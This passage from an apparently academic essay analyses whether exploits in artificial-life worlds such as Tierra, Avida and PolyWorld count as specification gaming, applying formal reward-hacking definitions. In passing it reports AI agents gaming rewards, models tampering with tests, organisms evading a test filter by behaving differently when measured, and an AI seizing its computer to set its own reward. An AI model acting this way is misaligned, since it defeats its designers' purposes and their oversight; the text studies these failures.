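Whether an organism has reproduced also depends partly on how reproduction is defined. In *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Life Forms*, Henz and Misra set out formal conditions for deciding whether a run of an artificial world shows evolution. One of the observer's first choices is how far an offspring may differ from its parent. In Tierra, an 80-instruction mutant produced the first 45-instruction parasite, which counts as reproduction under a loose limit but not under a strict one.

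Ray needed such rules for his records. In one version of his software, the program that saved new genotypes named one only after it had replicated twice and produced at least one identical offspring. In some chaotic periods of his long runs, many kinds of self-replicating organism coexisted, but none produced offspring even of its own size. An observer who counted only identical copies would have found hardly any reproduction at those times, although the memory was full of organisms making other organisms.

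When a hyper-parasite attacks a parasite, the parasite's processor keeps working but produces copies of the hyper-parasite. The parasite is still reproducing if we count the births its processor brings about, but it has stopped if we count copies of its own genome. Although it does well on the first measure, it is the one being exploited, and those births do nothing for its own line.

### Success that depends on the neighbours

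An objective in engineering is often a function that gives each candidate a fixed score, and optimisation searches for candidates with higher scores. An organism's reproductive success in Tierra is not fixed, because it depends on which other organisms are present.

Ray demonstrated this by building two organisms by hand from parts of the ancestor. One had 46 instructions, with the code for self-examination and the copying loop, and the other had 64, with the code for self-examination and the copy procedure. Neither could replicate alone, but together they both did, and they formed a stable partnership. We therefore can't say how well the 46-instruction organism reproduces without knowing what is next to it.

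The same is true of the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed it between two organisms of a resistant 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. Alongside the ancestor, it persisted indefinitely, its numbers rising and falling in a Lotka–Volterra cycle, as in models of predators and prey. The parasite's advantage over the ancestor kept reversing even though neither program changed.

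A simplified calculation shows how this can affect the population as a whole. Take the estimate that, with equal time slices, a parasite next to a host copies itself 1.72 times as fast as the host does. Suppose also that each parasite can use the code of only one neighbour, which is a host or a parasite at random. If a fraction x of the organisms are parasites, their average speed is 1.72(1 − x), and the average speed of the whole population is

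(1 − x) + 1.72x(1 − x)

Parasites are faster than hosts until their share of the population, x, reaches about 0.42, so selection favours them until then. But the population's average speed peaks earlier, at about 1.08 when x is 0.21. As x rises from there to 0.42, the average falls back to 1, its value before parasites appeared. Selection therefore first raises the average and then lowers it. The calculation is crude because real parasites can search past their nearest neighbour and failed searches shorten their lives. Ray's populations also cycled, whereas the modelled one would settle.

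Birch reviews more general results of this kind. He separates four claims that people may have in mind when they say that selection maximises fitness. The first is that a population is in a stable equilibrium exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum, and the second is that selection always increases this average. The other two are about individual organisms. The third is that a population is in equilibrium when every organism has the best strategy available to it, and the fourth is that selection moves the population towards that state.

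Neither claim about averages holds in general when fitness depends on how common each type is. A population can even settle at a point where its fitness is at a minimum. (Mixing genes from two parents causes further failures, but those matter less in Tierra, where organisms normally copy a single genome.) The claims about individuals are better supported. At x = 0.42 in the calculation above, hosts and parasites copy equally fast, so no organism would do better as the other type. This is a Nash equilibrium, where each organism does as well as it can given what the others do, but the population has gained nothing. Birch argues, however, that theory alone cannot guarantee that evolution reaches such a state. The environment must stay the same for long enough, and mutation must be able to supply the better strategies. Tierra meets the first requirement poorly, because much of an organism's environment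 consists of other evolving organisms.

The best-known attempt at a general guarantee is R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". It equates the rate of increase in average fitness with a particular variance in fitness, which cannot be negative. On the modern interpretation, the theorem is correct but covers only the part of the change that would have happened if each gene's average effect on fitness had stayed the same. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposes treating this part as the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch objects that selection changes how common genes are, which often changes their effects, so in those cases selection cannot act in a constant environment. For the parasite, Fisher's partial change would include the speed it gained from using hosts but leave out the hosts it displaced.

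Birch suggests looking for cases where selection maximises something under particular conditions. Ray's optimisation runs are probably one such case, since their programs kept shrinking until they reached a local minimum in size. The cycles of hosts and parasites are not, because no fixed function of a program's code keeps increasing throughout them.

Leaving more descendants could still be a fixed objective even though an organism's success at it depends on its neighbours. Checkmate is a fixed objective in chess, although the best move depends on the opponent. Similarly, when several AI systems learn by competing against one another, their designer can keep the reward fixed even as the behaviour that earns it changes. The dependence on neighbours rules out only a fixed scale on which a parasite is a better or worse reproducer than the ancestor.

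### A condition or a target

The rules of chess make checkmate the goal, but no rule in Tierra requires organisms to reproduce. An organism that never reproduces loses no points. The reaper eventually removes it, as it removes nearly every organism, and it leaves no descendants. On this view, reproduction is a condition for a line of organisms to continue. We mistake it for a goal because all the organisms we find in memory come from lines that met this condition.

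Henz and Misra define natural selection without reference to a goal, which suits this view. They treat it as a statistical inference by an observer, who must find that organisms reproduce at different rates and that these rates are correlated with inherited differences. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a philosophical comparison of four definitions of fitness, reaches the related conclusion that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all four. It adds that this explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. If that is right, treating fitness as evolution's objective confuses a measurement of the process with a goal.

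But the word "condition" understates how competitive the process is. Someone who meets the minimum height for a fairground ride gains nothing by being taller. In Tierra, an organism that reproduces ten times leaves more offspring than one that reproduces once, and because memory is limited, its descendants crowd out the others. The RNA experiment was also competitive, because each transfer carried over only 8% of the mixture. A line of molecules had to multiply 12.5-fold between transfers to maintain its numbers, and Mills and colleagues kept shortening the time available. In Tierra, the organisms themselves raise the standard, since every faster program makes it harder for slower ones to stay in memory.

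This competition makes reproduction look like a target, whether or not anyone made it one. Mills and colleagues wanted RNA that multiplied quickly and adjusted their intervals to select for it. Ray added the reaper to stop the memory from filling up, and selection for speed followed as a side effect.

### The dispute about humans and evolution

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have had a similar dispute about human beings. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the disputed argument. Humans evolved under pressure to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. But they do not try to maximise it, so a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* contrasts humans with imaginary beings who care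 only about genetic fitness. These beings would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets if sweets became harmful to survival or reproduction.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares defends the modest claim that people regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. He separates this from a more controversial claim, that a future shaped by an AI would not be particularly good if the AI valued goodness only in the way we value genetic fitness.

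Others doubt that evolution had an objective for humans to miss. Kaj Sotala states his position in the title of his post, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, which is close to the philosophical view that fitness is a measure and not a goal. In a reply to So8res, the commenter TurnTrout objects that genetic fitness has no actual utility function, and asks whether it has to involve genomes or only the information in them. The blogger tailcalled, in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

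Who is right matters less for the question of gaming, because even if reproduction were evolution's objective, people who ignored it would be failing at it, not gaming it. Someone who chooses to have no children gets what they want but does badly on genetic fitness. Sims's falling creatures, by contrast, did well on speed but failed to give Sims what he wanted. Tierra's parasites differ from both, since they have no wants that could compete with reproduction and are good at reproducing when hosts are nearby.

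### Reproduction of a particular kind

To argue that the parasites game reproduction, one could still show that Ray wanted a particular kind of it. The tautology argument works only if the measure and the purpose are both reproduction as such. If Ray's purpose was narrower, an organism could reproduce and still defeat it. The dependence on neighbours would not rule this out, since a purpose can stay fixed while the ways of serving it change. Nor would the point that reproduction is merely a condition for staying in the process, because Ray would have wanted something more from it.

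Some of Ray's own words seem to support this. His two criteria for calling a system alive are self-replication and open-ended evolution, and he adds that synthetic life "should self-replicate". The 45-instruction parasite cannot replicate by itself. But Ray applies his criteria to a system, not to every organism in it, and in the same sentence he asks for structures and processes that the creator did not design or foresee. Anyone who thinks Ray required every organism to self-replicate has to explain why he reported organisms that cannot do so alone as one of his main results.

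## Testing an exploit against the definitions of specification gaming

Most definitions of specification gaming compare what someone told a system to do with what that person wanted, so applying them requires knowing both. If Ray never required every organism to replicate by itself, the 45-instruction parasite had no such requirement to evade.

### An objective and an intended outcome

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. The arm satisfied the literal specification, which was the height of that face, without achieving the intended outcome of a stack.

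Tierra has no reward, but Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of a task's specification, and Ray did design an environment. This broad usage makes sense in the blocks example, where the table, the arm and the reward together define a task. Without the reward, there would be a table with two blocks on it but no task. The broad usage helps us find where a specification went wrong, but it can't give Tierra an objective.

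Ortega and Maini (2018) divide specifications into three kinds, which *The governance misspecification problem* explains using the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The ideal specification would produce exactly what the designers want, in this case a boat that wins races. The design specification is the one they use, in this case to score as many points as possible. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the finished system does, and in this case the boat circled endlessly, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. A system is misspecified when its revealed specification differs from the ideal one.

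For Tierra, the revealed specification is the easiest to find. When all time slices are equal, "copy yourself in as few steps as possible" describes much of what the programs do. But anything that behaves regularly has a revealed specification (a river's might be "flow downhill"), so finding one is not evidence of a design specification.

The ideal specification is much harder to find because it depends on what Ray wanted. *The governance misspecification problem* makes a similar point about the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's famous rule, "no vehicles in the park". We can't tell from the wording alone whether the rule bans too much or too little. It bans too much if its only purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, since it also keeps out vehicles that emit none, and too little if its purpose is to prevent loud music, since people can carry speakers in.

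*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking without reference to an intended outcome. It examines AI models that could tamper with the tests of their work, and counts forbidden acts as reward hacking whatever their result. A model that alters a test counts as hacking even if its answer is correct, while one that only reads the test files does not, because the policy allows reading. Applying this definition to Tierra would require a prohibition, and the nearest one is Ray's rule against writing to another organism's memory. The parasite does not break this rule, so it would not count as hacking.

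### The definitions in symbols

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns an agent that follows a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function R assigns a reward to each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward the policy can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let R₁ be the proxy and R₂ the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

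J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the robot earns equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, no switch raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

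Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that hacking may not happen even when a pair is hackable.

The definition nevertheless remains in use. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) adopts its distinction between proxy and true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical and applies it to a set of two policies, one optimised and one for reference. Two policies are enough for a test in Tierra, which only has to check whether a particular change raised one quantity and lowered another.

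Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic proxy could meet this standard. They also want to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted, optimisation would make things worse, but it would be odd to say that the agent had hacked anything. They therefore require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy π₀, which represents ordinary behaviour:

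E[(R₁ − J₁(π₀)) × (R₂ − J₂(π₀))] / (σ₁σ₂) = r, with r > 0

E is the average over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. J is now an average reward instead of a total, so r is an ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

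J₂(π) < J₂(π₀)

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this definition in five environments, including a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward was minus the total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate under normal driving, but when the researchers optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely, while the cars waiting behind them on the ramps were stuck indefinitely. The median true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

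### From 80 instructions to 22

To test the change from Ray's 80-instruction ancestor to the 22-instruction program, we treat each program as a policy and its copying speed as the proxy, J₁. With equal time slices, the small program copies itself nearly six times as fast, so J₁ rises. Whether this counts as specification gaming then depends on what we use for J₂, the intended outcome.

Suppose first that Ray wanted reproduction, measured by copying speed. J₁ and J₂ are then the same function, so no change can raise one while lowering the other, and the pair is unhackable. The small program does better than the ancestor on the true reward and, in Krakovna's terms, achieves the intended outcome. The pair remains unhackable if the slicer changes. At a slicer power above about 1.35, the ancestor copies faster, so the small program does worse on both measures. This formalizes the earlier point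 that reproduction is hard to game when it is both the measure and the purpose.

If Ray wanted complexity, we need a way to measure it. The table uses four simple measures that we can calculate from Ray's listings. "Markers" are instructions that do nothing except mark places in the code.

| Possible measure of complexity | Ancestor | Small program | Does speed rise while the measure falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
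| Number of instructions | 80 | 22 | Yes |
| Instructions other than markers | 32 | 17 | Yes |
| Share of instructions that are not markers | 40% | 77% | No |
| Kinds of task performed (copying itself) | 1 | 1 | No |

The change counts as hacking on the first two measures but not on the others. The last row is a tie, which doesn't count because Skalse's definition requires the true reward to fall. None of these measures is very convincing. Padding a program makes it longer, and deleting markers raises its share of non-markers. Ray also hoped for diversity, but that is a property of a whole community, so we could not measure it by comparing two programs, even with a perfect measure of each one's complexity.

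Laidlaw's definition can give a different result from Skalse's even when both use the same measure, such as length. In an invented base population, three programs use the ancestor's copying loop and have 79, 80 and 81 instructions. They need about 829, 839 and 849 steps per copy. The shorter programs are faster, so speed and length have a correlation of almost exactly −1. Under Laidlaw's definition, speed is therefore not a proxy for length, and the shrinkage to 22 instructions is not reward hacking.

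A 45-instruction parasite with no host nearby cannot copy itself, so its copying speed is zero. Adding it to the base population changes the correlation to about +0.998. The average length of the four programs is then 71.25 instructions, and the 22-instruction program falls well below it. The same change now counts as reward hacking because the base population has one extra organism. Using the population at the start of a run doesn't avoid the problem, because every organism is then a copy of the ancestor, so both standard deviations are zero and the correlation is undefined.

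Laidlaw and colleagues say that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and choose a reward that suits it. Ray's imagined distribution might have been life on Earth, where natural selection has produced complex organisms as well as simple ones. This is probably the best argument for calling fast copying his proxy. But a designer normally chooses a proxy from alternatives, whereas selection for fast copying would have arisen in almost any world where self-copying programs compete for limited processor time and memory.

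The last possibility is that Ray intended no particular outcome. We then can't apply Skalse's definition, because it needs two reward functions and we have only one. We could use a constant as the second if we assume Ray was equally happy with every result. J₂ then never falls, so the pair is unhackable. Laidlaw's formula is undefined for a constant, because it divides by σ₂, which is zero.

The claim that the small program games nothing can therefore mean either that Ray did not care what evolved or that the definitions do not apply. Ray did care, because he hoped for a world of growing diversity and complexity, but he could hope for that without having any view on what an individual program should be like. If such a hope is too general to count as an intended outcome, the claim is better understood to mean that the definitions do not apply.

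### A population instead of a policy

The comparison so far treats each program as a policy with a fixed value. Skalse and colleagues evaluate every policy in the same environment, which works tolerably well for the ancestor and the small program because each runs its own code. But the parasite's speed depends on its neighbours, so it has no single J₁ to compare with the ancestor's.

It is also unclear whether evolution in Tierra counts as optimisation. Skalse and colleagues apply the term to any search that produces a sequence of candidates and tends to increase the proxy. Ray's optimisation runs, in which programs kept shrinking until they got stuck, seem to qualify. Populations of hosts and parasites may not, because in the simplified model described earlier, selection first raises the population's average copying speed and then lowers it.

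While the average copying speed is falling, the model has what looks like a hackable pair: J₁, an organism's own copying speed, and J₂, the population's average. When 30% of the organisms are parasites, a parasite copies itself 1.2 times as fast as a host, but each additional parasite lowers the average, so switching from host to parasite raises J₁ and lowers J₂. This would be specification gaming only if someone had wanted a high average speed, and Ray's stated hopes were for diversity and complexity.

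Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, drops the assumption of a single agent. Each agent optimises its own metric, an imperfect proxy for its own goal, so one agent's optimisation can damage another's. In one example, fishing groups in different regions each catch the local fish they can see, and together they push the whole population past the point of collapse.

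Manheim also describes "goal co-option", in which an opponent controls a system that its victim relies on. Tierra's hyper-parasites do something very similar when they take over a parasite's processor. The parasite clearly loses, but to call it a victim in Manheim's sense we have to assume that it has a goal, presumably its own reproduction. We do not have to assume that Ray lost anything.

### Cheating a host and cheating a designer

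Biologists have defined what it means for one organism to cheat another. In *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, Ghoul, Griffin and West justify the word by treating an individual as a maximising agent, partly in reply to a complaint that "cheating" misleadingly suggests conscious intent.

*The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) defines cheating as a trait that benefits the cheat and harms a cooperator, counting effects on relatives. The benefit and harm must arise because the benefit of cooperation goes to the cheat instead of another cooperator. A trait is cooperative only if it evolved at least partly because it benefits others. In *Microbial Primer* (2024), West and Griffin illustrate this condition with elephant dung, which is useful to dung beetles but is not a form of cooperation with them.

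Some defective viral genomes closely resemble Tierra's parasite. They lack the gene for replicase, the enzyme that copies the genome, and rely on replicase from complete genomes in the same cell. Leeks and colleagues describe how to test whether such a genome is a cheat by growing it and the complete genome separately and then together. A cheat should do worse than the complete genome when each grows alone but better when they are mixed, and the complete genome should do worse in the mixture than alone.

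The 45-instruction parasite appears to pass all three parts of this test where the slicer favours small programs. It cannot reproduce alone, it gains on the ancestor in a mixture, and it displaces hosts. But it is not a cheat under the definition, because the ancestor's copy routine is not cooperative. Ray wrote the routine so that the ancestor could copy itself, and its usefulness to parasites is a by-product. The 27-instruction organisms that Ray called cheaters fit the definition better, because they captured processors passing between social organisms that depended on one another. To call them cheats, one would still have to show that selection favoured this exchange partly because it helped the neighbours.

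Other biologists emphasise relative success. *Cheaters must prosper*, by Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, bases its definition of cheating on relative fitness to capture the danger that cheaters will spread. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* applies three separate terms to strains of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells cooperate to form spores. A strain exploits others if it produces proportionally more spores in a mixture than alone. It is a defector if it produces fewer spores alone than its ancestor does, and it cheats if it is a defector whose exploitation gives it an advantage over its partner.

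If we count offspring instead of spores, Tierra's parasite is an exploiter and a defector wherever it can use a host. It also cheats when the slicer gives every program equal time slices, because it then copies itself faster than the ancestor. With a size-neutral slicer, it copies itself slightly more slowly than the ancestor, so it still exploits its host but does not cheat it.

None of these biological definitions involves a designer, so an organism can cheat another without gaming anyone's objective. Leeks and colleagues count therapeutic interfering particles as cheats, though these synthetic particles exploit a virus just as their makers intend. Conversely, the 22-instruction program runs its own code and cheats nobody, but it would be gaming Ray's objective if he had wanted long programs and had used fast copying as a proxy for length. Whether an organism in Tierra cheats its neighbours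 therefore doesn't settle whether it defeated any purpose of Ray's.

### Faulty rewards and faulty worlds

Krakovna distinguishes between reward gaming, which exploits a badly designed reward, and reward tampering, which exploits a badly implemented one. The CoastRunners boat is an example of reward gaming, because its designers chose the wrong thing to score. An agent playing the video game Q*bert tampered with its reward when it found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. Tampering also covers more drastic possibilities, such as an AI system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward.

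The boundary between tampering and reward hacking is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted reward as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward. They add that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if its effects appear in the state of the environment. Failing to forbid it would then be a fault in the design of the reward function.

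*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) divides reward hacking into six categories, with separate ones for specification gaming, reward tampering and the exploitation of bugs in the environment. Under this scheme, exploiting a simulator's physics is not specification gaming, whereas Krakovna and colleagues say that it is. The scheme is of little help with Tierra, because it covers only reward hacking and Tierra has no reward.

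*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, and calls the distinction "necessarily fuzzy". In one example, agents meant to learn to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. The researchers fixed this by changing how the area's boundary worked, so the paper classifies it as an exploit of the environment. The paper would have classified it as reward hacking if the researchers had penalised the agents instead.

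The physics of a simulated world can be faulty when the world represents something else. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. Dharna and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs disappear. We can tell that the imitation was wrong because this does not work in the real game.

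Ray borrowed ideas from molecules and ecosystems when he designed Tierra, but he was not trying to reproduce the behaviour of any particular molecule, ecosystem or computer, so its physics cannot be an inaccurate imitation. Its code could still fail to do what he intended. If a programming error gave some organisms extra processor time, a program that took advantage of it would be exploiting a faulty implementation. The 45-instruction parasite does not depend on such an error.

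The environmental exploits that Dharna and colleagues describe come closest to covering the parasite. In such an exploit, the objective may express exactly what the designer wants, but the agent achieves it by unintended means. The parasite could qualify even if Ray's objective was reproduction itself, provided he had assumed that organisms would use their own code. A designer's response to an exploit is some evidence of whether they had made such an assumption. When the hiders in a hide-and-seek simulation learned to run away forever, the researchers put walls around the playing area. Ray, by contrast, used the parasites in further experiments.

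Another case in the same collection is more like Ray's. Simulations of walking robots usually restart if the robot's torso drops too low, but Batra and colleagues removed this rule. The robot fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit too, although Batra and colleagues had removed the rule to see what behaviour would appear without it, and the robot did something they had thought impossible.

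## Exploits of rules that had a stated purpose

An organism may follow a rule exactly and still defeat the purpose that the rule's author recorded, even in a world that gives no organism a score. Batra and colleagues' robot did not do this when it moved along on its hips, because they had removed the rule against falling and put nothing in its place.

To judge such a case, we need independent evidence, not inferred from the exploit, of what the author wanted the rule to do. We can then check whether the organism followed the rule and whether the rule failed to have its intended effect as a result.

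A program could hypothetically exploit Tierra's reaper. Ray picked two instructions that are hard to execute without an error, and let an organism move back one place in the queue whenever it executed one of them successfully. He says the queue makes vigorous programs live longer. A program that repeated one of these instructions to stay away from the head of the queue would comply with the rule and live long without being vigorous. Ray reports no program that did this, but he reports one that benefited from a rule about processor time.

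### The organism that claimed twice its size

In the slicer's size-neutral setting (p = 1), each organism's time slice is proportional to its size. Ray writes that in his long runs with this setting, large organisms could evolve "if there were some algorithmic advantage to be gained from larger size". The slicer was therefore supposed to not reward size itself, so that a large program would succeed only if its code was better.

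But Ray uses "size" in two ways. When he explains the slicer, he refers to genome size. Elsewhere he defines an organism's size as the size of its allocated memory block, and adds that this usually corresponds to the genome. Both numbers are 80 for the ancestor, but they can differ in Tierra because each program calculates how much memory to request for its offspring, and the offspring does not have to fill it.

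The program with the unrolled loop, which Ray found at the end of his fifteen-billion-instruction run, had 36 instructions in a block of 72. It measured its own length, doubled the result with an instruction that shifts binary digits to the left, and requested that much memory. The slice in this run equalled the size of the block, so each organism of this type received 72 steps per turn instead of 36. The number in a genotype's name is meant to be the number of instructions in its genome, but in Ray's records this one's name begins with 72, the size of the block.

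The copying loop uses the doubled number to count how many instructions remain to be copied, so an ordinary loop would have copied 72 instructions, half of them from beyond the end of the genome. The organism avoided this through its unrolled loop.

A minimal copying loop takes six steps to copy each instruction. The first four copy the instruction, subtract one from the count, and move to the next address in both the offspring and the parent. The other two test whether the count has reached zero and jump back to the top. The evolved loop goes through the first four steps three times before it tests and jumps, so it copies three instructions in 14 steps. A leftover instruction that Ray labels "junk" brings the total to 15, or five for each instruction copied.

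Because the count is doubled, the loop subtracts two for each instruction it copies instead of one. The three extra subtractions bring each pass to 18 steps, or six per instruction. Each pass copies three instructions and lowers the count by six, so the count goes from 72 to zero in 12 passes, after 36 instructions have been copied. If the length were not a multiple of three, the count would skip past zero and the test would not stop the loop.

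The table compares this loop with others under a size-neutral slicer. The last column gives the number of turns an organism needs to copy its genome, excluding steps outside the loop.

| Copying loop | Steps per instruction copied | Slice per instruction in the genome | Turns per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 22-instruction program | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Unrolled loop without the doubling | 5 | 1 | 5 |
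| Unrolled loop with the doubling | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The doubling adds one step per instruction but gives the organism twice as many steps per turn, so Ray counts the six steps as effectively three. The organism copies itself about 67% faster than it would with the same unrolled loop and an ordinary block. Its empty memory is also a disadvantage, but one that falls partly on other organisms. When the world's memory is nearly full, the reaper must free 72 places for each birth instead of 36 by removing whatever is at the head of the queue.

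Only the doubling might count as gaming. Unrolling a loop is good programming, the kind of algorithmic advantage Ray's setting was meant to allow. The doubling complied with the slicer's rule as coded, since an organism with a block of 72 received a slice of 72. Whether it defeated the rule's purpose depends on which size Ray had in mind. If he meant the block, the slicer remained neutral, and the organism got more processor time by occupying more memory. If he meant the genome, the slicer was no longer neutral, because this organism's instructions ran twice as often as those of an organism whose block fitted its genome.

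The second reading is better supported. It matches Ray's explanation of the slicer, and claiming memory and leaving it empty is hardly a better copying algorithm. His remark about algorithmic advantage concerns other runs with the same setting, which slightly weakens the evidence but also means he did not make up the purpose to fit this organism.

This case does not support the view that exploits game reproduction, because the organism reproduced on its own and did so faster. Nor did it obviously frustrate Ray's hope for growing complexity, since he presents the unrolled loop as an example of complexity increasing. But the organism probably gamed the slicer, so the claim that nothing in Tierra was gamed is too strong, even though the world had no objective.

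Ray does not report fixing the rule. He could easily have based the slice on the number of instructions each organism copied into its offspring, which his software already recorded. Instead, he admired the organism and joked that no human would write code in such a style "unless perhaps very intoxicated".

### Evolution with mutation switched off

When Ray wanted to study ecology in Tierra, he set the mutation rate to zero to stop evolution. If parasites were present, evolution continued anyway. Parasites copy sloppily and move pieces of code between organisms, which rearranges genomes without mutation. Ray had not worked out the mechanism, but he thought parasites probably fail to distinguish living code from dead or unfinished code. He solved the problem by also requiring organisms to breed true.

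The setting failed in its purpose even though the parasites complied with it. It would still be strange to say that they gamed it, because Ray gives no sign that scrambling genomes helped them reproduce, and a parasite with scrambled offspring probably reproduces less well. The organism with the doubled block, by contrast, got its advantage from the mismatch between block and genome.

The test must therefore also require that the organism gain from the rule's failure. With a written score, this usually doesn't need checking, because selection or training favours whatever raises the score. In a world without a score, a rule can fail for reasons unrelated to what selection favours.

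### Ofria's filter in Avida

Charles Ofria was studying how organisms in Avida adapt to high mutation rates, in an environment where performing tasks sped up replication. He wanted to separate that benefit from robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication speed from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication speed in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

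Lehman and colleagues recount that replication speed levelled off for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication speeds along each line of descent and removing, in the main population, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

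Lehman and colleagues wrote their account many years later, but the filter's purpose is hardly in doubt even without it, because the rule measured speed and removed fast organisms. Speed in the test environment was a proxy for speed in the population, and the organisms stayed slow in the test while becoming faster in the population. This is specification gaming on almost any definition.

However, the filter was an explicit criterion that Ofria added to the world. It measured each mutant and removed those with high scores, which makes it something like a fitness function in reverse. The case therefore can't show that organisms game anything in a world without such a criterion. The organisms gamed the filter, not reproduction, which they were doing faster than Ofria wanted, and his experiment was not an attempt to produce growing complexity.

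### PolyWorld's cannibals

The exploit in PolyWorld depended on a missing rule. Organisms there spend energy on everything they do, including running their neural networks, and regain it by eating. When they die, they turn into food. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes "indolent cannibals" that evolved in several of his simulations. They stayed near their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another.

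The cannibals were most common in early versions, where parents did not have to give their offspring any of their own energy. Each newborn's energy was created from nothing, and Yaeger says the organisms were exploiting "an essentially free energy source". He then made each parent give a fraction of its remaining energy, determined by one of its genes, and the newborn started with the sum of the two contributions.

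If a newborn starts with energy E and its parents use an amount c to mate and kill it, they could gain up to E − c by eating it under the old rules. Under the new rules, the parents supply E themselves, so they lose at least c. Yaeger could also set a minimum amount of energy for a carcass, so eating a newborn with very little energy may still have given a net gain. After the change, the cannibals appeared only in occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where organisms with poor control of their movements tend to collect.

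When Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms leave behind, colonies similar to the cannibals' still evolved. He concluded that their main benefit was a ready supply of mates. Yaeger (1993), in *PolyWorld*, the text of a talk, calls "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer". The list *Specification Gaming Examples* instead describes the cannibals roughly as breeding food, with children who serve as meals or as mates for producing more meals.

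Staying close to potential mates does not exploit a loophole, since any organism that needs a partner benefits from living near others. The free energy must also have contributed, because the colonies became much rarer once births used energy. Perhaps it mattered mainly because it kept producing neighbours with enough energy to mate.

Several features of PolyWorld suggest that Yaeger had wanted energy to balance all along. He describes the world as "a somewhat complex energy balancing problem", and he plotted the energy entering and leaving it as food to check that energy was conserved. Large, strong organisms have an advantage in fights but use more energy, and he intended this trade-off to create different niches. He also made neurons use energy to penalise larger brains. These energy demands have less effect when organisms can get energy without finding it.

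But Yaeger was describing PolyWorld after the repair, and his description doesn't show what he required of the early versions. He also doesn't report that the cannibals grew larger, stronger or brainier, as one might expect if free energy had made it unimportant how much energy those traits used. The killing and eating weren't violations either, because he had designed PolyWorld to include predation from the beginning.

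PolyWorld also had a written score at the start of runs in which the population could not yet maintain itself through births. Yaeger's "ad hoc fitness function" rewarded eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve and moving. If the population fell below a minimum, the software could add a random organism, breed two from a list of the highest scorers or, rarely, bring back the best organism so far. Once the population could maintain itself, the software stopped creating organisms and the score no longer affected evolution.

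Organisms that lived like the cannibals would have scored well on mating and badly on moving. The software may therefore have chosen some of their ancestors to breed because of their scores, though Yaeger does not say. The score cannot explain why the colonies lasted, because Yaeger describes only species from runs in which the population came to sustain itself.

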